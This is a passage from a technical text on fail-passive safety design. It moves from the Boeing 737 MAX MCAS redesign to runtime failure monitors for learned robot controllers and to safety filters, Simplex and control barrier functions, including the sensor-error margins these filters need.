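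A falsely high angle-of-attack reading from a single sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA (2020) describes how the design turned one wrong measurement into repeated commands. MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, at 0.27 degrees per second. A pilot could interrupt it with the electric trim switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, and five seconds later it moved the stabiliser again. Each command started from the stabiliser's current position, so the displacement could build up beyond what the crew could counter with the control column.

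The Lion Air aircraft had a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated, so the signal was electrically normal but wrong. The FAA calls such data "valid erroneous". The aircraft's air data units check the sensor's wiring, but a sensor that is miscalibrated or has a bent vane passes that check.

The redesigned software starts comparing the two sensors only once the flaps are up. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the computers disable MCAS for the rest of the flight, along with Speed Trim, the larger function that includes it. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for sensor tolerances and normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. A directive makes the change mandatory and, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, also requires a working alert for disagreement between the sensors.

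Sensor differences below the threshold still reach MCAS, so the software takes the middle value of the two current angles and its own previous output. If the previous output was 2 degrees, one sensor correctly reads 5 and the other wrongly reads 10, the middle value is 5 and the false high reading has no effect. If the faulty sensor reads too low, the output follows it as the angle rises and MCAS acts late, which is the less dangerous error here. MCAS can also now act only once for each episode of high angle, and a limit on its total movement leaves the pilots enough control with the column alone.

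This design is fail-passive if one angle-of-attack reading is wrong. With only two sensors, the computers cannot tell which is right, so they stop using both for MCAS, which then sends no further commands to the stabiliser. Under the definition in *AC 120-28D*, the failure must cause no significant deviation in the aircraft's path or attitude. Handover is also easy, because MCAS works only while a pilot is already flying by hand.

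Speed Trim no longer moves the stabiliser when the aircraft departs from its trimmed speed, and the column feels lighter than the rules require in some manoeuvres near a stall. Boeing and the FAA tested stalls with and without these functions and found the basic stall characteristics acceptable in both cases. A SPEED TRIM FAIL light stays on until the end of the flight, and the alert requires no immediate action.

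On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the crew of the same aircraft had met the same fault, switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The FAA took this as a sign that an average crew could identify and handle the problem, and its first response to the crash was to mandate a revised emergency procedure. Four months later the Ethiopian aircraft crashed. For the redesign, the FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

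Boeing also added a monitor that compares the trim commands of the two flight control computers. It uses an up/down counter and trips when the commands have differed for a cumulative second. During development flights, a warning light came on because the two computers were working with slightly different input data, so Boeing changed the software to make the standby computer use the active computer's data for the comparison. This removes a source of false alarms, but a wrong angle now affects both calculations equally. The monitor can therefore detect a faulty computer but not a faulty sensor, which the comparison of the two vanes has to detect.

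The redesigned MCAS does not always withdraw when a sensor fails. If an air data unit detects an electrical fault in one sensor's circuit, it stops marking that sensor's angle as valid, and MCAS continues with the other sensor. This has some logic, because the fault identifies the bad channel, whereas a disagreement between the sensors does not. But MCAS then depends on one sensor again, with nothing to compare it against. The FAA considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and if one occurred, the false angle could cause only a single MCAS command of at most 2.5 degrees.

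## Detecting abnormal situations in learned perception and policies

A trained network that estimates distance from camera images can pass all the checks described so far while giving the distance to shelves behind a glass partition instead of to the glass. Suppose workers have put up a partition 1.5 m ahead of the warehouse vehicle, and the network outputs 3.5 m, the distance to the shelves. Frames arrive on schedule, and the output falls by 4 cm per frame, as expected from the wheel count. The output also matches the distance expected from the floor markers, because the vehicle's map does not yet include the partition.

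A controller that turns images directly into movements offers even less to compare, because no second instrument measures what the right movement would have been. Monitors therefore look for indirect signs of trouble in the inputs, internal calculations or commands of the learned controller, which roboticists call a policy. Most recent experiments concern vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output a short sequence of arm movements.

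### What an alarm can mean

An alarm from such a monitor can mean that the input is unusual, that the controller will fail its task, or that the system will become dangerous. Each of these can occur without the others, though people often treat them as the same thing.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) reports how scene changes affected a simulated robot arm whose vision-language-action (VLA) model failed 26% of its runs under normal conditions. Repainting the walls red-brown, a conspicuous change, left the failure rate at 27%. Moving the camera by 3 cm and turning it by 3 degrees raised the rate to 47%. A monitor that measures only how different the picture looks could easily rate the repainted walls as more dangerous than the moved camera.

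Failing a task is also different from causing harm. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a VLA 180 times with injected faults, such as a rotated movement command or a steady force on the hand. The arm completed its task in only 7% of runs, but it left its permitted workspace, which counted as unsafe, in 46%. In at least 47% of runs, therefore, it failed the task but stayed within the workspace.

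A fail-passive design must detect danger early enough to act. An unusual input may justify driving more slowly, and a failing task may justify a second attempt, but neither necessarily requires disengaging the controller.

### Four kinds of monitor

| Kind | What it takes in | What it puts out | What engineers fit it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the training data | Images, states or internal activations | How unfamiliar the input is | Normal or successful runs |
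| Uncertainty or inconsistency of actions | Several proposed action sequences | How much the proposals disagree | Often only a threshold, from successful runs |
| Readout of internal activations | Numbers inside the controller's network | A failure score or an estimate of progress | Failed and successful runs, or successful ones alone |
| Recoverability | The robot's physical state | Whether a given fallback can still save it | Many trials of that fallback |

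**Distance from the training data.** The oldest form of this monitor describes each input by a list of features $z$ and measures how far the list lies from the training average $\mu$, allowing for the normal spread and correlation of the features, which the matrix $\Sigma$ holds:

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features are from average, taking into account how the features vary together. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they tend to rise and fall together. An image with both features one unit above average has a distance of about 1. If one feature is a unit above average and the other a unit below, the distance is about 4.5, even though each value is ordinary by itself.

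Newer methods use neural networks to detect unfamiliar inputs. In random network distillation, engineers train one network to reproduce the outputs of a second network, which has random weights, on the training data. The first network's error tends to be larger on inputs unlike the training data, so it serves as a measure of novelty.

These monitors need no examples of failure, but they respond to novelty whether or not it matters. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on simulated arm tasks. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The monitors' AUROCs were between 0.87 and 0.90 on tasks in their own training data, but between 0.63 and 0.67 on new tasks, presumably because a new task looks unfamiliar even when the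 arm performs it well.

**Uncertainty or inconsistency of actions.** Many controllers plan a sequence of movements, carry out the first part and then plan again. The end of the old plan and the start of the new one cover the same moments, so a monitor can compare them. If the warehouse vehicle's successive plans pass a pillar on the left, then on the right, then on the left again, something is probably wrong. STAC, a component of Sentinel, makes this comparison and needs no recordings of failures. Sentinel was first published in 2024 and restated in Agia's *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026).

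A controller can also be consistently wrong, for instance by steadily carrying the wrong object to the bowl. Sentinel therefore adds a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to check whether the task is progressing. Agia tested the combination on controllers that closed boxes, covered objects and pushed a block in simulation, and on a real robot that tucked in chairs.

**Readouts of internal activations.** A network that turns images into movements computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. A small second model can learn to compute a failure score from them. SAFE, a monitor that several of these papers use for comparison, learns from both failed and successful runs.

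Progress probes need only successful runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues label every moment $t$ of a successful run of length $T$ with the share of time remaining, $1 - t/T$, and fit a linear formula that estimates this share from the activations. During operation, the monitor compares the estimate $\hat{\zeta}_t$ with the share that an average successful run of length $\mu_T$ would have left:

$$s_t = \hat{\zeta}_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\right)$$

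If successful runs take 20 seconds on average, half the time should remain after 10 seconds. An arm that has not yet grasped the bowl may produce an estimate that 0.8 of the time remains, which puts it 0.3 behind schedule. The calculation takes about 0.03 milliseconds because the controller has already computed the activations. But the score measures lateness, so a slow run can raise an alarm even if it would have succeeded, and a fast, violent mistake may not register until the run falls behind.

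**Recoverability monitors** ignore the task and estimate whether the fallback could still take over successfully. For the warehouse vehicle, this means checking the braking condition $d \geq v^2/2a$. A walking robot has no such formula, so Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, trained a monitor on simulations of a balancing controller on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints.

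They define a function $g(x)$ that measures how far the state $x$ is from standing still and upright. The recoverability value is the closest the robot is expected to come to that condition within three seconds if the balancing controller takes over now:

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{0 \le k \le K} g(x_k)\right], \qquad x_0 = x$$

Here $K$ is 150 steps of 0.02 seconds. In a simpler version, $g$ is 0 when the robot stands stably and 1 otherwise, so $V$ is the probability that the fallback fails. Ordinary simulation runs rarely reach states near the limit of what is recoverable, so Feng and colleagues trained a second controller to push the robot into unfamiliar but not hopeless states and then ran the balancing controller from there. The finished monitor switches to balancing if $V$ is too high or if the state is still too unfamiliar to judge. Treating an unusual state as a reason for caution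 about the fallback is better than treating it as a sign of failure.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses two networks. One scores the current image for signs of failure, and the other predicts the scene after the proposed movement and scores that too. If either score is too high, the system raises an alarm. Replacing the proposed movements with those from another run of the same task lowered the second network's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) from 0.76 to 0.67, which shows that its prediction depends on the movement as well as the image.

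These ideas predate VLAs. Researchers introduced random network distillation in 2019 to guide exploration in reinforcement learning. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, trace work on detecting changed dynamics to a 2021 paper by Danesh and Fern, who set up benchmarks and used recurrent networks as predictors. In 2022, Farid and colleagues published a failure predictor with statistical guarantees for robots that steer by camera. SAFE followed in 2025. The main difficulty was already present in the early papers. A controller's actions determine what it sees next, so its observations are not independent samples.

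### Setting a threshold on successful runs

Whatever the score measures, the designer has to decide how high it may go. Failed runs are rare, varied and sometimes expensive to produce, so the usual method uses successful ones. The designer collects $n$ successful runs that played no part in training the monitor, records the highest score in each and sorts these peaks. To allow a false alarm in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of successful runs, the designer sets the threshold at the peak in position

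$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

counting from the lowest. With 60 runs and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 55th. The argument behind the rule, known as conformal calibration, is short. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the other 60, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 61 places in the combined ranking. Only six of those places lie above the threshold, so the probability of a false alarm is 6/61, or 9.8%. The score can come from any network, however poor, and its values need not follow a normal distribution.

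The guarantee is narrower than it may sound:

- It covers false alarms only. A monitor that outputs random numbers satisfies it and detects almost nothing.
- It is an average over possible sets of calibration runs. With 60 runs, the true false-alarm rate of one particular threshold typically lies between about 6% and 14%.
- It counts runs, not hours. A vehicle that makes 100 successful trips a day would still stop without cause about ten times a day.
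- It needs enough runs. With five, even the highest peak gives a false-alarm probability of one in six, so no finite threshold can guarantee 10%.

Jadhav and colleagues ran into the last limit when testing on real robots. They had five calibration runs per task, so they set the alarm to a target of 50% and reported no false-alarm rate for the real runs.

Using the peak score of each run matters because a monitor checks its score many times. If a designer allows a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 100 independent moments, 63% of successful runs will contain at least one false alarm. Liu and colleagues compare such per-moment thresholds with a band that covers the whole run, since normal scores can be higher in some phases of a task than in others.

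### When conditions change

Conformal calibration assumes that the new run and the calibration runs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. A bumped camera, dimmer lamps or an updated controller breaks that assumption. Successful runs may then score higher and cause more false alarms, or failures may no longer stand out. The guarantee on the threshold therefore no longer holds in many of the situations the monitor is meant for.

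A change can raise all of a monitor's scores by the same amount, which can be fixed by moving the threshold, or it can stop failed runs from scoring higher than successful ones, which no threshold can fix. Jadhav and colleagues found the second problem in 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on small real robot arms. A fixed monitor had an already weak AUROC of 0.62 on the task they had fitted it to, and 0.54 after an unannounced switch to another task and another version of the controller.

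The remedy keeps most of the monitor's network fixed but refits its last layer after each run, once it is known whether the robot succeeded. This raised the AUROC after a switch to 0.66. The updated monitor did no better than the fixed one in the first ten runs after the switch, but by runs 21 to 30 it reached 0.71, against 0.51 for the fixed one. When nothing had changed, updating made the monitor slightly worse.

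A separate rule moves the threshold $\tau$ after each successful run:

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + \eta\,(A - \alpha)$$

where $A$ is 1 if the run raised a false alarm and 0 otherwise. With $\eta = 0.05$ and a target of 10%, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a quiet success lowers it by 0.005. The two movements balance when one successful run in ten raises an alarm. This rule does not assume exchangeable runs. After $N$ successes, the overall false-alarm rate is guaranteed to lie within $21/N$ of the target, whatever has happened in the meantime. After 1,000 successes that is about two percentage points. After 100 it is 21 points, which guarantees almost nothing.

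In simulation, the average false-alarm rate stayed between 8% and 9%, but the rate rose to 19–37% when the lighting and the objects changed together. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers the whole history rather than each condition within it. With both changes, the controller failed in 45% to 78% of runs, depending on the set of tasks. That left only about 13 to 33 successes per block of 60 runs for adjusting the threshold, so the rule adapted most slowly when the controller failed most often.

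Updating the threshold after every run, including failed ones, would be faster but would target the wrong quantity. On one set of tasks, that version cut false alarms to 0.5% but caught only 29% of failures, compared with 94% for the rule that uses only successful runs.

### Accumulating evidence within a run

A monitor that repeats an ordinary 5% significance test at every step will eventually raise a false alarm. Anytime-valid tests limit the probability of a false alarm over the whole run, however often the monitor tests. Cao and colleagues apply such a test to a barrier certificate, a learned function $B$ that assigns each state a number. The expected value of $B$ should not rise while the system remains safe. If it keeps rising, the certificate no longer describes the real system.

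The test resembles a series of bets against the certificate. It starts with a stake of $M_0 = 1$ and multiplies it at every step:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,\big(1 + \lambda_t\,[B(x_{t+1}) - B(x_t)]\big)$$

The bet size $\lambda_t$ depends only on what has happened so far. If the certificate is valid, the bets do not win on average, and the probability that the stake ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. To limit the false-alarm probability to 5%, the alarm sounds when the stake reaches 20. A steady gain of 10% per step triggers it in 32 steps, whereas an isolated jump soon loses its effect, much as in the cumulative-sum test.

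The limit applies to a single run, so a robot that makes many runs will still produce false alarms. The test also does not guarantee that it will detect an invalid certificate within any particular time, and an alarm does not show that danger is near. In one simulated system, Cao and colleagues added a disturbance that made the certificate invalid. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of a million runs, but no run became unsafe.

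### Detections and false alarms in recent tests

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested several monitors on the same 600 simulated runs of a VLA, half of which failed. At a threshold that allowed false alarms in 5% of successful runs, the progress probe had detected 19% of failures halfway through the run, 54% after three quarters and 64% by the end. A version of SAFE with a memory of earlier moments detected 37%, 59% and 72% at the same points, but it was trained on 300 failed runs as well as 300 successful ones.

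Half of the test runs were failures, but the share should be far lower in normal operation. If one run in a hundred fails and the probe is as accurate as it was in the tests, then in 1,000 runs it would catch about six of the ten failures and raise about 50 false alarms. Nearly nine in ten alarms would be false.

On 120 runs of a real arm, the ranking is less clear. Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.78 for the probe, the highest of all the monitors, but the values they list for the six tasks average only 0.72, below the 0.76 of a novelty monitor that uses the same activations. The probe scored 0.87 on stacking blocks but only 0.26 on pouring coffee beans, which is far below chance and means it mostly rated failed moments as better than successful ones. A few spilled beans take up little of the image and can follow from normal movements, so they may barely change the controller's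 activations.

STAC, the action-consistency half of Sentinel, did poorly in later comparisons. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.48 in simulation, and Liu and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 0.51 to 0.58 in three simulated settings, where 0.5 is chance. On three real tasks it reached 0.55 to 0.72. These tests omitted the vision-language model and used different controllers from Agia's, so they do not refute the original results, but they suggest that a designer should retest a consistency monitor on each new controller.

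Liu and colleagues also found a trade-off between timing and accuracy. One action-uncertainty method raised its first alarm after an average of 16% of a failed run, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.53. It was early mainly because it raised alarms nearly everywhere. On another controller, a method that combines novelty with action uncertainty reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81 but took 81% of the run to raise an alarm. ReAP averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.80 and a detection time of 41% of the run across four simulated settings, but it had the advantage over the novelty methods of training on failed runs.

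### Elapsed time and a negative result

Some of these scores may detect failure partly through run length, since a failed run often continues until a time limit while a successful one ends early. Jadhav and colleagues found that elapsed time alone could detect every failure on one set of simulated tasks with a false-alarm rate of 10%. When they compared runs only up to the length of the shortest success, the same score fell to an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which is chance level. The progress probe's score includes elapsed time, so a stuck arm scores higher the longer it stays stuck. The probe's whole-run results use the highest score reached, so they may overstate how well the activations themselves indicate failure.

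Mittag and colleagues control for changes in a detector's score over the course of a run by comparing each score after a fault with the score at the same moment in a fault-free twin run. In an earlier test, this method lowered one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54. In their new study, eight of fifteen detectors appeared to find faults in fault-free runs when the scores compared were not from matching times.

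Mittag and colleagues started from an idea in physics that some processes look wrong when played backwards. They trained one network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and another to predict the previous state from the next one. They hypothesized that the contrast between the two would reveal abnormal transitions better than forward prediction alone, since a transition that is simply hard to predict should be hard for both networks.

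Mittag and colleagues tested the method in six simulated environments, with ten separately trained controllers in each. The faults in the main comparison were noise on every reading, readings that randomly dropped to zero, a sudden shift in all readings and a stuck actuator. The method had the highest average AUROC of the fifteen detectors, 0.958, but this was not significantly different from the AUROC of a control version with only the forward network, of the same size and with the same calibration. The control version was also better on a second measure of accuracy and raised its alarms sooner. Averaging the score over 20 steps improved the AUROC by 0.040, and including information about the action improved it by 0.010. They recommend the simpler version because looking backwards made no measurable contribution.

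That version is a learned form of the residual from the previous section, combined with averaging over several readings. It could suit a system with ordinary state measurements and no good physical model. The test provides limited evidence about sensor failure in operation. Its three sensor faults were made by editing finished recordings, so the controllers never reacted to the false readings, and delayed readings were suitable for testing in only two of the six environments and were left out of the main comparison. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. At a threshold that catches 95% of faulty moments, 12.8% of healthy ones also exceed it, which is about six false alarms a second at 50 readings a second.

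### Which monitors could trigger a withdrawal

A monitor can support a fail-passive design only if it triggers while the fallback can still work and has been tested together with the fallback. The table compares the experiments on these two points.

| Experiment | When the alarm came | Did a fallback run? |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 0.58 s before the torso hit the ground, on average, under the strongest pushes | Yes, a balancing controller |
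| Cao and colleagues | 52 steps before the arm would have left its workspace, in one example run | Yes, a stop with locked brakes |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | After 60% of a failed run, on average, in simulation | No |
| Jadhav and colleagues | Before the length of the shortest success in 48% of failures, in the main simulated test | No |
| Liu and colleagues | After 41% of a failed run, counting missed failures as 100% | No, the real robot's alarms were only recorded |

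The last three rows give little information about danger, because an alarm after 60% of a run may come before or after the arm has knocked over the bowl. Jadhav and colleagues point out that an alarm raised before the end time of the shortest successful run may still come after the failure has become irreversible. These monitors could still be useful for an arm that can safely stop at almost any moment, because a late alarm then mainly wastes time.

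The humanoid monitor comes closest to what a fail-passive design needs, because it predicts whether the fallback will work. Feng and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated trials at each of seven push settings. With a healthy walking controller and no push or a very short one, the monitor never interrupted. Under the strongest pushes it predicted every fall, yet switching to the balancing controller reduced falls only from 12.2% to 8.9%. The 0.58 seconds are counted from when the monitor predicted a fall with near certainty, which is late for restoring balance. Feng and colleagues suggest using that time for a fallback that reduces harm. The time is long enough for the warehouse vehicle's 0.27-second response but too short for a person to respond.

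They repeated the trials with a walking controller subject to heavy noise and sensor blackouts. In trials without pushes, falls dropped from 35% to 10.6%, a much larger benefit. But the monitor interrupted 93% of these trials, so in more than half of all trials it stopped a walker that would have stayed upright. That may be acceptable for a robot with failing sensors, which should not be walking anyway. The average lead time of 0.58 seconds comes from the healthy controller and may not hold during blackouts. Feng and colleagues also describe their learned values as uncalibrated, so neither result has a statistical guarantee. They demonstrated the monitor only qualitatively on the physical robot.

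Cao and colleagues lowered the alarm boundary early in the run to detect faults sooner, which weakened their guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With this boundary, stopping the arm at the alarm cut the number of faulty runs that left the workspace from 83 to 19 out of 180. With the standard boundary, 40 runs left the workspace. There were no alarms in the fault-free runs. In some of the runs that the stop did not save, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated to raise an alarm. All six faults affected the arm's movement, not its sensors, so the experiment tests the stop better than it tests the detection of a bad measurement.

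The monitor's computing time also delays the response. On the hardware that Liu and colleagues used, STAC took 224 milliseconds to compare repeated action proposals, including the controller's calculation. The warehouse vehicle would travel 45 cm in that time. ReAP's image check took 10 milliseconds, during which the vehicle would travel 2 cm.

When an alarm stops the robot, a monitor that learns during operation can't find out whether the run would have failed. The updating method of Jadhav and colleagues needs that outcome, and their real-robot results come from replayed recordings in which no alarm stopped a run. A company could collect some of the missing outcomes by letting some runs continue after an alarm, but only where continuing would not risk harm.

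A monitor can also share the fault it is supposed to detect. Progress probes read the activations that the controller computes from its camera image, so the probe misses the glass partition just as the controller does. On the physical humanoid, the recoverability value depends on estimates of the body's speed and height that a small network computes from other sensors. The barrier test has the same weakness. If the whole state estimate freezes, $B(x_{t+1}) - B(x_t)$ is zero, so each step multiplies the stake by 1 and the evidence stops growing while the robot continues to move.

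## Keeping a safety filter sound when its measurements are wrong

A monitor with a 0.2 m threshold doesn't detect smaller errors in the warehouse vehicle's distance reading, and it takes a moment to confirm larger ones. In both cases, the safety filter keeps checking commands against a wrong distance. Whether the vehicle still stops in time depends on how the filter uses that distance and how much error its designer allowed for.

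### The recoverable set

A filter must act before the vehicle touches the wall, so it needs an earlier boundary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two sets of states. The allowed set contains every state that breaks no rule at this moment, which for the vehicle means any distance from the wall above zero. The recoverable set contains only the states from which some available manoeuvre can keep the system in the allowed set from then on. In the paper's example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in the allowed set but not the recoverable set, because it can no longer stop in time.

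For the warehouse vehicle, the recoverable set is the one that the braking condition defined earlier:

$$h(d, v) = d - \frac{v^2}{2a} \geq 0$$

At 2 m/s and 0.6 m from the wall, $h$ is −0.4 m and a collision is certain. At 1 m/s and the same distance, $h$ is 0.35 m and the vehicle can still stop. The boundary also depends on the brakes. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, the vehicle needs 2 m to stop from full speed, and a filter that still uses a stopping distance of 1 m intervenes too late even with a perfect distance reading.

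Most machines have no such simple formula, so their filters can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state. The filter accepts the state if the simulated path stays in the allowed set and ends in a small set that engineers have proved safe, such as standing still clear of the wall. Hobbs and colleagues note that a longer simulation reduces the need to find a large safe set in advance, but makes the prediction more sensitive to noise. For example, an error of 0.1 m/s in the measured speed shifts the predicted position by 0.1 m after one second and 0.3 m after three.

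### Simplex: switching to a backup

The Simplex architecture puts a switch between the learned controller and the actuators. In each cycle:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. A simpler backup controller computes its own command.
3. A monitor checks whether the state is about to leave the recoverable set.
4. The decision logic passes on the learned controller's command if recovery will still be possible in the next cycle, and the backup's command otherwise.

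The vehicle covers 4 cm per cycle at full speed, so the decision logic has to switch while $h$ is still at least 0.04 m. If it waited until $h$ reached zero, it could switch up to one cycle too late.

Engineers only need to prove that the monitor, the switch and the backup work. They can retrain the learned controller without repeating that proof, because the guarantee does not depend on how the controller chooses its commands.

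The same arrangement can protect a human pilot. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, predicted an impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

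A design with a separate condition for returning control, as recommended earlier, is called "latched". Auto GCAS, for instance, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

In a Simplex design, the monitor uses the state estimate, and the backup often does too. The warehouse vehicle's braking routine does not use distance, so a wrong distance can only make the switch happen at the wrong time. The F-16's recovery manoeuvre also depends on the aircraft's estimated attitude. Hobbs and colleagues note that a failed inertial navigation system could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system's requirements therefore forbid an automatic recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed.

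### Control barrier functions: changing the command as little as possible

A second kind of filter adjusts the command gradually. It uses a control barrier function $h$, which is non-negative in the states the system is allowed to occupy. From any of those states, there must be a command within the actuators' limits that keeps $h$ from falling below zero.

Van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard form. The state $x$ changes at the rate

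$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)\,u$$

where $u$ is the command, $f$ describes the motion when the command is zero, and $g$ describes the command's effect. The command must satisfy

$$\nabla h(x)\,\big(f(x) + g(x)\,u\big) \geq -\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. The function $\alpha$ is zero when $h$ is zero and increases with $h$, so $h$ may fall quickly far from the boundary, more slowly near it, and not at all once it reaches zero.

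Many commands may satisfy this inequality. The filter picks the one closest to the learned controller's command $u_L$ from the set $U$ of commands that the actuators can carry out:

$$u^{*} = \underset{u \in U}{\arg\min}\; \lVert u - u_L \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the inequality above}$$

If $u_L$ already satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it unchanged.

For the warehouse vehicle, let $u$ be the acceleration, between −2 and 2 m/s². The rate of change of $h$ is then $-v(1 + u/2)$. With $\alpha(h) = 2h$, the inequality becomes

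$$u \leq \frac{4h}{v} - 2$$

| Distance at 2 m/s | $h$ | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2 m | 2 m/s² |
| 2 m | 1 m | 0 |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | −1 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 | −2 m/s² |

If the learned controller keeps commanding a constant speed, the barrier-function filter starts to brake gently 2 m from the wall. A Simplex switch would let the vehicle continue at full speed until it is about 1 m from the wall and then brake as hard as possible. A larger factor in $\alpha$ makes the barrier-function filter brake later and more abruptly.

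The formulas contain the true state $x$, but the computer has only an estimate $\hat{x}$, which it uses to evaluate $h$, the gradient of $h$, $f$ and $g$. If the estimate is wrong, the filter can keep $h(\hat{x})$ non-negative while $h(x)$ drops below zero.

### A working filter that hits the wall

Suppose the vehicle has a switching filter that brakes at a measured 1 m, and every reading is 0.5 m too long. The filter brakes at a true distance of 0.5 m, and the vehicle reaches the wall at

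$$\sqrt{v^2 - 2ad} = \sqrt{4 - 4 \cdot 0.5} \approx 1.4 \text{ m/s}$$

The filter switched at exactly the measured distance its designer chose, so it has not malfunctioned. Its log would show the vehicle stopping safely in front of a wall half a metre beyond the real one.

The barrier-function filter does only slightly better. With the settings above, it starts slowing the vehicle at a true distance of 1.5 m, and the vehicle still hits the wall at about 1.15 m/s. Braking early and gently provides a small margin, but that margin wasn't designed to cover sensor error.

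### The margin and its price

A designer can make the filter brake earlier. To cover the 0.2 m bias that the monitor can miss and the 0.12 m travelled while it confirms a larger fault, braking has to start at

$$1 + 0.2 + 0.12 = 1.32 \text{ m}$$

Adding the two figures, instead of taking the larger, covers faults that occur one after the other. The sensor may already be reading 0.2 m too long when it jumps to 9 m, just before the filter would have braked. The true distance is then 1.12 m, and confirming the jump uses up 0.12 m, which leaves the 1 m that the brakes need. If the designer also allows the 0.34 m from the earlier time budget for switching and building up brake force, braking has to start at 1.66 m.

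The next table leaves those 0.34 m out and shows what happens if the reading is too long by a constant amount and no monitor intervenes.

| Reading too long by | Braking at a measured 1 m | Braking at a measured 1.32 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | Hits the wall at 0.6 m/s | Stops 0.22 m before the wall |
| 0.2 m | Hits at 0.9 m/s | Stops 0.12 m before the wall |
| 0.32 m | Hits at 1.1 m/s | Just stops in time |
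| 0.5 m | Hits at 1.4 m/s | Hits at 0.85 m/s |
| 1 m | Hits at 2 m/s without braking | Hits at 1.65 m/s |

The margin cannot replace the monitor, because the margin alone would not prevent the collision when the error is 0.5 m. The monitor normally confirms an error of this size within three readings, since it is ten standard deviations of the residual.

This margin limits the vehicle even when its sensor is perfect. At a measured distance of 1 m, the filter now permits only 1.65 m/s instead of 2 m/s. The vehicle must also stop 0.32 m from the wall, so it cannot get closer than that to a shelf. Scaling the 0.12 m margin with speed would let it creep to within 0.2 m. In an aisle where metre-long vehicles follow one another at the shortest safe distance, each vehicle takes up 2.32 m instead of 2 m, and the aisle carries 14% fewer vehicles per hour.

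An overcautious filter can also lose its users' trust. In a 1995 study for Auto GCAS, pilots flew towards the ground and started to recover when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Any allowance for measurement error has to fit into that time. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. Auto GCAS also lets pilots choose a mode for low flying that has smaller buffers but gives less protection.

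### Tightening the constraint by an error bound

The margin of 0.32 m comes from one sensor and one speed. A more general method starts with a bound $\delta$ on the estimation error, so that the true state always lies within $\delta$ of the estimate. The filter then requires $h(\hat{x}) \geq \varepsilon$ instead of $h(\hat{x}) \geq 0$, where $\varepsilon$ is the most by which an error of that size can make $h$ look too large:

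$$\varepsilon = \max_{\lVert \Delta \rVert \leq \delta} \big[h(\hat{x}) - h(\hat{x} + \Delta)\big]$$

If $h(\hat{x})$ is at least $\varepsilon$, the true $h(x)$ cannot be negative. When the maximum is hard to compute, designers can use $L_h\delta$ instead, where $L_h$ is the steepest slope of $h$, but this usually makes the filter more cautious than necessary.

For the vehicle, it is natural to bound the errors in distance and speed separately. If the distance may be 0.2 m too long and the speed 0.1 m/s too low, then at a measured 2 m/s

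$$\varepsilon = 0.2 + \frac{2.1^2 - 2^2}{4} \approx 0.30 \text{ m}$$

A third of this allowance comes from the speed error, which a designer who thinks only about the range sensor could easily overlook.

The bound itself has to come from a model of the estimator. Take the simplest case, in which the computer knows the speed exactly and corrects its distance estimate at a rate $\ell$ per second. If the initial error is at most $e_0$ and no reading is ever wrong by more than $\bar{v}$, the linear bound that van Wijk and colleagues give reduces to

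$$\delta(t) = e_0\,e^{-\ell t} + \bar{v}\,\big(1 - e^{-\ell t}\big)$$

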